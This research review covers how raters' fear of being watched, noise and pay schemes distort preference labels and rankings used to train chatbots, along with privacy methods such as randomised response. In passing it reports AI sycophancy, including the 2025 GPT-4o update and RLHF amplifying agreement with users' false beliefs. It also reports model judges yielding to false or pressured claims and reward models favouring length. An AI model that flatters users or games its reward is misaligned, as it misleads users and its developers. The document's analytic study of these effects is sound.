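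*On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that, for reinforcement learning in general, when errors in the reward average out to zero and spending can't reduce them below a certain level, the best plan is to buy the cheapest annotations and rely on averaging. That plan works only if raters don't share a reason to err.

Even a small shared shift can grow in training. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, a preference share moves from 50 to 53 per cent, which adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, that would raise the chance of the favoured response from 50 to 65 per cent. A reward model rarely gets many labels for one pair, but it pools similar pairs, so a shift that recurs across election questions can lead it to score declining to answer more highly. These calculations assume ideal conditions, and nobody has measured the size of the effect in a commercial system.

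### Corrupting labels on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026), Wu tested how much damage wrong labels do and whether anyone would notice them.

Wu first had 50 people, recruited online, each compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses and explain some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the page asking for an explanation showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants objected to only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One person chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

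The result suggests that asking raters to explain or confirm their labels is a poor way to find out whether somebody has changed them. The page displayed only one response, though, and many labelling tools keep both in view. Nor does the result mean that 91 per cent of the choices were arbitrary. In about a third of the swaps, the explanation described the response the person had originally chosen, so some memory of it remained.

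Wu then tried 15 language models as judges. After a model had chosen a response and given reasons, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 per cent. When the models at first gave only a choice, without reasons, four became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

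Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched 91 per cent of the time. None of the 15 models is among today's leading ones, and newer models may switch less often. Still, replacing human raters with models doesn't automatically remove the influence of a reviewer whose opinion is known.

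In the last experiment, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in about 161,000 of Anthropic's human preference pairs, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on them. Wu left the test labels unchanged and measured the reward margin, which is the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and pairwise accuracy, which is how often the preferred response gets the higher score.

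The margin halved when 16.3 per cent of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6 per cent for the larger one. Accuracy changed little, falling for the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20 per cent and 4.5 points with 30 per cent. The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain the difference. If 90 per cent of raters prefer one response to another, the gap between their scores is 2.2. Reversing 16 per cent of the labels at random cuts the gap to 1.2, but accuracy is unaffected because it depends only on which response scores higher, and that stays the same.

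Wu also checked whether the damaged reward models could still pick good answers. A chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the one it scored highest, and an undamaged reward model scored the pick. Choosing from all 64 raised the score by 0.335 when the labels were clean, but did not raise it when half were reversed. Labels with a 50 per cent chance of being reversed carry no information, so this loss is unsurprising. But the damaged model had partly learned to reward length, and its own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers, which could mislead a developer.

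Large errors can also go unnoticed outside experiments. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found it only by manual inspection, months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

An older study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), found similar tolerance for noise. Training still helped when 45 per cent of the labels were wrong. When the noise rate was below 30 per cent, raising it by ten percentage points lowered performance by less than ten points.

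Wu's random reversals are a poor model of how a reviewer's presence might change labels, because they affect every topic equally and always pull preferences towards an even split. Suppose that one pair in 20 concerns a contested subject, and that being watched changes a tenth of the labels on those pairs, all in the same direction. Only 0.5 per cent of all labels would change, a twentieth of the lowest reversal rate Wu tested. Accuracy would probably stay the same, but the change would be enough to turn a true 60 per cent preference for direct answers on those subjects into a tie.

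One of Wu's variations comes closer to the effect of a reviewer, whose opinion should have the most influence on close calls. Wu reversed the 30 per cent of labels on the pairs with the closest scores. The smaller reward model then disagreed with the version trained on the original labels on 40 per cent of test pairs, nearly as many as when Wu reversed half of all labels at random (44 per cent). Reversing the clearest 30 per cent produced only 23 per cent disagreement. This is worrying, but Wu reversed every label on the close pairs, while a reviewer would probably change only some. The 2024 study also found that different kinds of noise did similar harm at the same rate, so Wu's result may depend on the data.

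### When a shift changes a ranking

Labels that compare finished models become win rates, and leaderboards often convert these to Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If one model wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with another, the gap between their ratings is:

$$400 \times \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rise in win rate from 50 to 55 per cent is therefore worth about 35 points. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, the top model had 1,527 points and the fifteenth had 1,493, so that shift in all its comparisons could lift the fifteenth model to first place. If the shift affected only one comparison in ten, it would be worth about 3.5 points, which could still reorder the models in sixth to tenth place because they were all within three points of each other. Arena's visitors have little reason to fear a reviewer, so these figures only give a sense of scale.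 A company that ranks its models with paid raters could find similarly narrow gaps between their scores.

A few votes can change a ranking when models are closely matched. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes could change the top model on what was then called Chatbot Arena. They searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, so removing the same number at random would usually leave the top model unchanged. Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert raters and carefully chosen prompts, were less sensitive to removed votes.

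A shift cancels out if it affects both models equally. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies judges that are language models, but the algebra applies to people as well. Let $\theta$ be the true share of a model's answers that are acceptable, $q_1$ the chance that a judge accepts a good answer, and $q_0$ the chance that a judge rejects a bad one. The share that the judge accepts is:

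$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

If the judge makes errors at the same rates for models A and B, subtracting one share from the other gives:

$$p_A - p_B = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

A judge's errors shrink the measured difference between two systems but don't reverse it, provided the judge does better than chance. Suppose 70 per cent of system A's answers are acceptable and 66 per cent of system B's. A judge who accepts 90 per cent of good answers and rejects 80 per cent of bad ones will record 69.0 and 66.2 per cent, which reduces A's lead from 4 percentage points to 2.8.

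If A is blunter, and raters who expect a reviewer to dislike bluntness accept only 80 per cent of its good answers, A's recorded share falls to 62 per cent and B appears better. This problem is unlikely to affect a comparison between two versions of one chatbot that decline political questions equally often, but it could affect a comparison between a chatbot that declines them and one that answers.

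Model judges often have different error rates for different models' answers. When Fiedler had Mistral Large grade biology answers, $q_1 + q_0 - 1$ was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3, where 1 means a perfect judge and 0 a useless one. In one biology comparison, a correction that assumed equal error rates ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found that judges' error rates varied a lot between pairs of models.

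The correction that Fiedler examines works backwards from the recorded share:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

The formula also works for preferences, with $\theta$ as the true share who prefer A. To use it, a company must know its raters' error rates, which it might estimate from items with checkable answers, such as 17 times 24. In the election example, unwatched raters would get 85 per cent of such items right, and the formula would correct their 57 per cent to the true 60. Watched raters would get 95 per cent right, and the formula would leave their 50 per cent unchanged. The check would make the watched raters' labels look better, although they are worse, because raters don't misreport a multiplication to please a reviewer.

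Using the same raters for training and evaluation can hide a shift in their labels. If they favour cautious answers because a reviewer can see their labels, a chatbot trained on those labels learns to be cautious, and the same raters then give it good marks.

### What an average can hide

The labels most at risk of shifting are probably those on political questions, potentially harmful requests and when a chatbot should refuse, because raters can often guess what the employer wants on these items.

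However, some safety items are less sensitive to changes in the labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on noisy labels kept high scores on safety items unless all the labels were random, while their scores on difficult chat and reasoning items fell more. An average over "safety" may include both decisions that are easy for most raters, such as whether to help build a bomb, and harder ones, such as whether to explain the side effects of a large overdose.

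A shift in labels could affect how much a chatbot flatters users, because raters may reward agreement even when they don't share the user's opinion. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied chatbots' tendency to endorse users' false beliefs. They proved that if raters' preferences lead a reward model to score agreement above correction on average, even light training on those scores makes the chatbot agree more. The effect nearly disappears if the original chatbot almost always gives the same kind of answer, because there are then few answers of the other kind to reinforce.

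To see how common this is, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others, so an average over all the questions would mix two opposite changes.

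Shapira and colleagues also point out that raters can favour agreement with users on both sides of an issue. A test for political bias might then show none, because the chatbot agrees equally with left-wing and right-wing users.

In 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says that offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI thinks a new reward signal based on users' feedback probably contributed. The case shows that good overall results can coexist with a serious change in behaviour, but it isn't evidence about observation, because the users weren't answering to an employer.

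Contested items need to be tested separately because a shift in their labels can be too small to detect in the overall win rate. If one item in 20 is contested, a ten-point shift on those items changes the overall win rate by half a point, while the standard error with 1,000 labels is about 1.6 points. Detecting the shift reliably would take about 390 independent labels on contested items from watched raters and as many from unwatched ones. With an ordinary mix of items, each group would have to label about 7,800 to reach 390 contested ones.

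### Tracing the damage back to labels

A company that suspects a bias can also look for the labels responsible. An influence function estimates how a model's performance on a trusted set of examples would change if one training label counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply this to reward models:

$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell(d)$$

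Here $\nabla \ell(d)$ is the direction in which the label $d$ affects the training error, $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the model, and $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the direction that increases errors on the trusted examples. A positive value means the label increases those errors.

Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 preference pairs after reversing some labels to favour longer responses (6.6 per cent of the pairs) or, in a separate test, more sycophantic ones (4.2 per cent). Given a random biased label and a random unbiased one, the method ranked the biased label as more harmful 80 per cent of the time for length and 71 per cent for sycophancy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Because so few labels were biased, the labels the method flagged for sycophancy would probably still include more unbiased ones than biased ones.

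They also searched the original data for labels biased towards length. People who reviewed the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 to be wrong and 38 correct, and called the rest ties. Among 100 labels picked at random, 13 were wrong. The method therefore works better as a guide for human reviewers than as a filter that deletes labels automatically.

As few as 50 trusted examples were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, the score for detecting length bias fell to 62 per cent.

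The need for trusted examples is a bigger obstacle when observation is the suspected cause. If a company's senior reviewers supply the examples, the method will flag raters who disagree with those reviewers, including those who resisted the pressure to conform. A small set of labels that similar raters gave in private on contested items would work better. The company could then check whether the method flags labels from watched sessions more often than labels from unwatched ones. If so, that would suggest the problem lies in the working conditions rather than in individual raters.

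## Can raters be checked for care without being pushed towards an opinion?

Some raters guess when nobody checks their work, but raters who expect a check may learn to give whatever answer the checker prefers. A company that buys preference labels has to worry about both problems.

Careless work is common enough to matter. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), Mechanical Turk workers had to mark the important words in a text. When workers needed an approval rate (the share of their past work that clients had accepted) above 80 per cent, about 17 per cent of the annotations had no words marked. With a cut-off of 95 per cent, the figure was about 1.7 per cent.

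Filtering by past approvals therefore seems to keep out much of the worst work. But it also makes every rejection more serious for workers, because those whose approval rate falls lose access to future tasks. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and discarded 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete. About 40 per cent of the remaining workers said that how often a client approves work affects how much effort they put in.

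Some checks don't influence raters' opinions, but don't make raters more careful either. Clients often set a minimum time for a task, and 41.5 per cent of the workers in the survey said they spent the extra time on other things. Huang, Fleisig and Klein also quote a Reddit user's post about a different survey, in which fast workers were threatened with rejection: "did that survey, made some lunch, checked my text messages then submitted".

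### Scoring raters by agreement

A more common check is to compare a rater's labels with an expert's. Suppose an expert labels 100 of the pairs a rater has labeled. In 80 of them, one response is clearly better. The other 20 concern contested subjects, such as whether a chatbot should discuss the 2020 election. The table shows how three invented raters would score, rounded to whole pairs.

| Rater | Matches on 80 clear pairs | Matches on 20 contested pairs | Score |
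|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, and copies the reviewer's opinions | 76 | 19 | 95% |
| Guesses on 30% of pairs, but shares the reviewer's opinions | 65 | 16 | 81% |
| Careful, and honestly disagrees with the reviewer | 76 | 4 | 80% |

The careful rater who disagrees with the reviewer scores lowest, just below one who guesses on nearly a third of the work. A rater who wants to raise a score of 80 per cent can gain at most four points by reading the clear pairs more closely, but 15 by adopting the reviewer's opinions.

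A rater with a minority opinion still scores badly if the check compares them with the majority of other raters instead of a reviewer. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and criticises the habit of treating disagreement as error. Standard measures of agreement improve when a company removes the raters or items that cause disagreement, even if the remaining labels are no better. The majority opinion also depends on which raters are included. In one project the paper describes, changing the demographic make-up of a simulated jury changed 14 per cent of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

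Munir and colleagues also argue that the threat of non-payment makes workers suppress their own views and guess "what the requester wants". The research they cite for this seems to rely largely on workers' accounts of their jobs rather than on comparisons of labels. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) adds evidence from clients' documents. Its researchers conducted 55 interviews, mostly with data workers in Venezuela and Argentina, and analysed 210 sets of task instructions. They found warnings about bans and non-payment, and prompts to think about what the client wanted.

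Many workers therefore probably try to guess the client's answer. But the evidence doesn't show how often the guess replaces an honest opinion, since much of the work involved sorting images or search results, where the answer the client wants may just be the right category.

### Asking the same rater twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose that the company show a rater some pairs twice and count how often the two labels match.

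Their model assumes that a rater handles a share $\eta$ of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. A careful label favours response A with probability $p$, the share of people who prefer A. An expert picks A with probability $p_e$. The chance that the rater's label matches the expert's is then:

$$P(\text{matches expert}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

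For a batch of different pairs, $c$ is the average of this product. If people are evenly split, $c$ is zero, so careful raters and guessers match the expert equally often. For a repeated pair, the chance that the rater gives the same label again is:

$$P(\text{matches own earlier label}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

Here $\delta/2$ is the chance that even a careful rater gives a different label the second time. This formula doesn't contain $p$, so a rater can have unusual opinions and still score well.

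The table applies both formulas to pairs where 60 per cent of people prefer A and the expert picks A 80 per cent of the time. The last column adds a rater who always picks A because they know the company prefers it.

| Check | Careful on every pair | Careful on 80% of pairs | Always gives the approved answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the expert | 56% | 54.8% | 80% |
| Matches own earlier label, if careful raters contradict themselves on 1% of pairs | 99% | 89.2% | 100% |
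| Matches own earlier label, if careful raters contradict themselves on 20% of pairs | 80% | 74% | 100% |

Suppose a company wants an 80 per cent chance of catching the rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs, and at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing the careful one. If it checked raters against the expert's labels on these close calls, it would need more than 10,000 pairs. If it instead repeated pairs and flagged anyone with two or more contradictions, 27 repeated pairs would be enough, provided careful raters contradict themselves only 1 per cent of the time.

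Liu, Wang and colleagues also estimated how many labels an expert would have to inspect in real preference datasets. In three of the four datasets, keeping errors reasonably low would take roughly 100 to 500 inspected labels per rater, even assuming, generously, that the expert knows exactly how many people prefer each response. They point out that a company with that much expert time could just have the experts do the labelling.

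Repeated pairs have less of an advantage if careful raters are often inconsistent, as the findings of Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. If careful raters contradict themselves on 20 per cent of pairs, the company needs about 290 repeats instead of 27. A strict pass mark would also penalise careful raters who are undecided.

The last column of the table shows a more serious limitation. A rater who always gives the approved answer never contradicts themselves, so they get a perfect score, as does a rater who always picks the longer response. Self-consistency checks can find raters who guess, and they remove one reason to copy an expert, but they can't show whether a stable answer is sincere.

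### Connecting pay to the result

A check affects behaviour mainly through its consequences. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two ways of paying for quality, an all-or-nothing bonus for passing a test and pay that rises linearly with the measured score. In their model, care takes effort, the rater chooses how careful to be, and the company sees only the results of $n$ checks.

They measure how much worse off the company is than if it could see the rater's effort directly. As the number of checks grows, this loss shrinks in proportion to:

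$$\text{bonus: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}} \qquad\qquad \text{linear pay: } \frac{1}{n}$$

If the company raises the number of checks from 100 to 400, the loss falls to a quarter of its earlier size under linear pay, but only to about 44 per cent under a bonus. No other contract can make the loss shrink at a faster rate than linear pay does. The bonus does worse because a rater who is almost certain to pass gains little from working harder. Raters therefore put in less effort until they have a real chance of failing, and the company then has to pay them for bearing that risk.

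These are mathematical results, not an experiment with raters, and they assume that people dislike uncertain pay. If someone cares only about the average payment, a suitable linear contract already works as well as observing their effort directly.

Linear pay could also make conformity more tempting if raters' opinions affect their quality scores. If the company paid a dollar for each percentage point of the agreement score from the earlier example, the careful dissenter would lose $15 by scoring 80 instead of 95. With a fixed bonus for scoring above 75, the same person could disagree without losing money, unless an unlucky sample brought their score below the threshold. So a company that can't keep opinions out of its quality score may be better off with a pass mark, despite the weaker incentive to take care.

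### Golden questions

Golden questions can check whether raters are careful without scoring their opinions, provided the answers aren't matters of opinion. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give two criteria for choosing them. The right answer should be highly certain, and the question should look like ordinary work. If careful people would split evenly on a question, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the rater was paying attention. If raters can recognise the test questions, they can take care only on those.

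They suggest using a reward model to find pairs on which it is very confident, then having people review those pairs. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the existing label for more than 90 per cent of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

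They then recruited 90 people through Prolific, a site for online studies, to choose the safer of two responses in nine pairs. Two pairs were golden questions, and people received a bonus worth half their base pay only if they got both right. In one golden question, a user wanted to make a former partner feel bad on social media. One response advised against it, and the other suggested hurtful comments. For half the participants, the golden questions also contained an instruction to pick a particular response, which made them easy to spot.

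| Type of check | Accuracy on other pairs, among people who passed | Among people who failed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 |
| Questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless raters somewhat better, by about four points, but with only 45 people in each condition, that difference could easily be chance. The experiment also had no group without golden questions, so it doesn't show that these questions made anyone more careful.

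Golden questions on contested subjects would do more harm than a badly chosen test of attention. If a company marks "declines to discuss the election" as correct, raters who fail the question learn the company's opinion and can apply it to every similar pair. Choosing questions with a reward model doesn't rule this out, because a model trained on labels from raters who had already deferred to their employer could make very confident predictions about a political question for that reason alone. A company could guard against this by first asking people with different political views to label the candidate questions privately, and dropping any they disagree on.

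Raters might then notice that political pairs never contain a test and stop reading them closely. To prevent this, the company could test raters with two equally direct answers about the election, one of which gives the wrong date. A rater has to read both to find the mistake, but doesn't need an opinion about whether the chatbot should have answered.

### Paying raters to predict each other

Economists have also designed a payment method, called peer prediction, for questions with no answer key. It pays people according to how their answers relate to those of others. A simple version gives a rater one point for matching a colleague's label on the same pair, and subtracts one if the rater's label on another pair matches the colleague's label on a different pair. The subtraction removes the reward for always choosing the same side.

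Suppose the better response appears equally often on the left and the right, and that two careful raters agree on 80 per cent of pairs. Their answers on unrelated pairs match half the time, so each earns 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3 points on average. If both always click on the left, their answers always match, on the same pair and on unrelated pairs, so each earns 1 − 1, or 0 points.

But if both raters pick whichever response they think the company prefers, they agree on every shared pair and match on only half of the unrelated ones. They each earn 0.5 points, more than they would by being honest. Agreeing to choose the longer response would work just as well. So peer prediction discourages lazy clicking, but it can increase the pressure to conform when raters can easily coordinate.

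A rater who knows that their opinion is unusual also has a reason to hide it. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is meant to solve this. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how many others will give it. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{\text{share who gave the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

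Suppose 30 per cent of raters say a chatbot should decline to discuss the election, but raters had predicted, on average, that 20 per cent would. Each rater who gave that answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41. Those who said it should answer score ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13, so the minority scores higher in this case. A second payment, for accurate predictions, discourages raters from distorting them.

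The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who favours declining will then usually expect that opinion to be more common than others predict, so reporting it honestly looks like the best choice. This holds only if many respondents take part, start from similar beliefs and expect each other to be honest. A rater who thinks everybody else is copying the company may do best by copying it too.

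The serum also requires an extra question for each pair, and most raters would have to trust that honest answers earn them more. A bonus of a few cents won't persuade someone to answer honestly if they think they could lose the job over an unwelcome label.

### What would be lost without accountability

A company could avoid all these problems by making labels anonymous and paying everyone the same, but it would then have little defence against fraud. One person with several accounts could vote many times, and a client could do little about a rater who clicked at random.

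Raters can also use a language model to do the work for them. Huang, Fleisig and Klein cite an estimate that between 33 and 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers did this for a summarising task in 2023. Today's models would make it much harder to detect. A rater who pastes each pair into a chatbot could pass most golden questions and give consistent answers on repeated pairs, but the labels would no longer record a human preference. Screen monitoring might catch this even when checks on the labels would not.

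Peer reviewers who signed their names were at least as careful as anonymous ones, which is another reason to keep some accountability. But being identifiable may make less difference to paid online workers than this suggests. In the survey by Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 51.3 per cent of workers said they knew about Mechanical Turk's traceable worker codes but hadn't changed their behaviour because of them. People can misjudge what influences them, though, and almost 80 per cent also said they would answer a question untruthfully if it seemed to violate their privacy.

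The sycophantic GPT-4o update could be taken as a warning against relying on feedback that nobody reviews. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI believes a new reward based on users' ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

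The case supports checking what a model learns from ratings, but it is weak evidence that raters need closer supervision. Users may have read the answers carefully and sincerely liked the flattering ones, and they might have given the same ratings with their names attached.

It also shows why a company should listen to people who disagree with its measurements. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks included no test specifically for sycophancy, and the company let good results from users outweigh the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good.

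### Separating quality control from opinions

Companies can hold raters accountable for care without letting the people who check their care also judge their opinions. Accountants use a similar arrangement, called separation of duties, in which no employee both approves and records a payment. The table shows how this could work for labels.

| Who | Can see | Cannot see | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
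| Quality staff | Labels on checkable items, with a code for each rater | Labels on contested items | Pay and access to work |
| Research team | Labels on contested items | Raters' names and codes | How to use the labels |
| Outside organisation | The list that links codes to names | Any labels | Whether an investigation meets the published conditions for revealing a name |

The company would pay raters a fixed amount for contested labels, or pay them for their time, regardless of which responses they chose. Raters could lose work only for failing golden questions or for fraud. To discourage guessing on the contested pairs, the company could repeat some of them and have a program report only whether a rater's two labels matched. Quality staff would look into raters whose labels matched about as often as chance, without learning which responses they chose.

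The outside organisation would need to be independent of the vendor, because a vendor that holds the names and also hands out work can still punish raters. Written explanations would also have to be hidden from quality staff, since they can reveal both an opinion and who wrote it.

Deciding which items count as contested is harder. Employees who think their company's policy is obviously right may classify an opinion as a fact, so that raters' answers to it affect their pay. The company could instead collect private labels on a sample and treat any question that divides raters as contested. This would fail if the company had recruited only raters who agree with it.

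Better selection could reduce the need for penalties. Huang, Fleisig and Klein recommend paid qualification tasks, which let a client train or screen workers before the main job instead of rejecting their work afterwards. Munir and colleagues recommend matching tasks to people's measured cognitive skills, such as working memory, over intrusive monitoring. They report research in which this matching raised accuracy by 5 to 20 per cent. They also want workers to be able to refuse a project that conflicts with their community's values without harming their own ratings. For preference labels, raters would also need the right to disagree with the company about the answers on projects they accept.

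Instructions can tell raters that they may give their own opinion. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) includes an example from a team that collected labels for toxic comments. The team told annotators that it expected a variety of interpretations and wanted their personal best judgement. It also explained the purpose of the work and paid well above the minimum. The team thought this would encourage annotators to draw on their own experience, but the example doesn't compare their labels with those of annotators who received ordinary instructions.

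Such a promise is unlikely to work if raters still lose pay after disagreeing. Workers in the survey by Huang, Fleisig and Klein complained about unexplained rejections, which leave a rater guessing whether they made a careless mistake or gave an unwelcome opinion. If the company rejects work only for errors on checkable items, it can show the rater the mistake.

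## Can single labels be hidden while totals are still measured?

Having separate offices hold raters' names and their answers protects raters only if everyone follows the rules. But an AI company often doesn't need to know what any one rater thinks. It may need only the share of raters who want a chatbot to say who won the 2020 election, and it can estimate that share without learning any single answer for certain.

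Protections differ mainly in whom the rater has to trust. A promise of confidentiality requires the most trust, because the company still holds the name and the label together, and the rater must believe that nobody will look. Removing the names helps a little, but the rater has to trust whoever removes them, and a worker code or an unusual set of answers may still identify the rater. If an outside organisation holds the names, the rater must believe that it would refuse to hand them over. The strongest protection is for raters to reverse some of their own labels at random, such as by tossing a coin, before sending them. Raters then don't have to trust anyone with their true labels, because the company can't tell which labels were reversed.

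### Reversing labels at random

Stanley Warner introduced this method, called randomised response, for surveys in 1965. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to preference labels. The rater sends the true label with probability $q$ and the opposite label otherwise. If $q$ is 0.75, the rater can toss two coins and reverse the label only when both land heads.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer the direct answer about the election. Three-quarters of them say so, and a quarter of the other raters also send "direct" because of the coins. The company therefore sees 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40, or 55 per cent. Because it knows $q$, it can apply the correction that Fiedler examined for judges' errors, with $q$ as both accuracy rates, to get from the observed share $s$ to the true share $p$:

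$$p = \frac{s + q - 1}{2q - 1} = \frac{0.55 + 0.75 - 1}{0.5} = 0.60$$

The price is a noisier estimate. With $n$ labels, its variance is:

$$V = \frac{s(1-s)}{n\,(2q-1)^2}$$

When the true share is near 50 per cent and $q$ is 0.75, this variance is four times that of an ordinary question, so the company needs four times as many labels for the same precision. That is still far fewer than a list experiment needs. The multiple rises for lopsided questions, to about nine if 90 per cent of raters agree.

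Computer scientists measure the protection with a privacy parameter, $\varepsilon$, which for this method equals $\ln(q/(1-q))$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. Seeing the label can change an observer's odds about the rater's true preference by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, which is 3 when $q$ is 0.75. In that case, an observer who initially thought the two preferences equally likely would be 75 per cent sure after seeing the label. One who was already 90 per cent sure would become 96 per cent sure if the label matched their guess and 75 per cent sure if it didn't.

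| Chance of sending the true label | $\varepsilon$ | Labels needed, compared with an ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 25 times as many |
| 75% | 1.1 | 4 times as many |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.6 times as many |
| 99% | 4.6 | 1.04 times as many |

These figures describe the protection for a single label, but a rater may give hundreds. With $q$ at 0.75, a rater who prefers the direct answer in all 50 contested pairs would send "direct" about 37 times, while one who always prefers declining would send it about 12 times. A reviewer who can see all 50 labels could easily tell these raters apart.

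Protecting everything a rater sends requires more noise on each label as the number of labels grows. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that for a total privacy parameter of $\varepsilon$, a rater who gives $m$ labels needs a parameter of $\varepsilon/m$ for each. With a total of 1.1 and 50 labels, each true label would be sent unchanged only 50.5 per cent of the time. At a fixed total, extra labels from the same people make the estimate worse. With 1,000 raters, the standard error is about 3 percentage points if each gives one label, 9 points for ten labels and 20 points for fifty. A company using this method should therefore ask many raters about one or two contested pairs each.

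Noise also interferes with quality checks. A careful rater who gets 95 per cent of golden questions right would appear to get only 72.5 per cent after the coin flips, so those questions have to stay free of noise.

The rater must also control the coin. If the labelling software reverses labels after the rater clicks, the rater has to trust the software. A screen-capture tool, like the one some Outlier projects require, could record the click before the software changes it. Using a physical coin avoids this, but the company can't check whether the rater tosses it.

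### Noise that comes too late

Research on training language models now often uses a related guarantee, label differential privacy. Under this guarantee, changing one label can change the chance of any particular result by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, again. The central and local versions differ in who adds the noise. In the central version, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains, a trusted curator sees the raw data and adds noise before publishing anything. In the local version, people randomise their own data because they don't trust the collector.

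Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, use central protection. They want to stop someone who has the trained model from working out which response a rater preferred, and mention harassment and employment discrimination as possible harms. The company training the model still has every true label, so their method could reassure a rater who worries about outsiders but not one who worries about the company.

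The same is true of *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026). It trained models on answers to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion and gender equality, and added the noise long after people had answered. Altering the labels at random generally harmed the model's predictions less than adding noise during training, but some of the good results came with very weak protection. At $\varepsilon = 9$, on a question with four possible answers, the chance of altering a label is below one in 2,000. The training set had 1,500 examples, so the method would probably have changed none of them, yet a company using that setting could truthfully advertise "differential privacy".

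Central methods still give some idea of how well a model can learn from noisy labels. Jiang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Anthropic's human preference data with $\varepsilon = 1$, which reverses about 27 per cent of labels. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the response people had preferred.

| Training method | Agreement with people's preferences |
|---|---|
| True labels | 66.2% |
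| Randomly reversed labels, without correction | 62.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 64.9% |

Their method randomly changes how strongly each label affects training, and sometimes makes a label count backwards, so that the average effect is right. A company could get the same result without holding the true labels. Let $\ell(z)$ be the ordinary training error for a label $z$ that a rater has already randomised, and $\ell(\bar z)$ the error for its opposite. The company can train on:

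$$\frac{q\,\ell(z) - (1-q)\,\ell(\bar z)}{2q-1}$$

This equals the error on the true label when averaged over the coin tosses. For direct preference optimisation, it also produces exactly the same random adjustments as Jiang and colleagues' method. The small loss of accuracy in their experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to the loss to expect from local protection, provided raters follow the instructions and the company protects each label separately.

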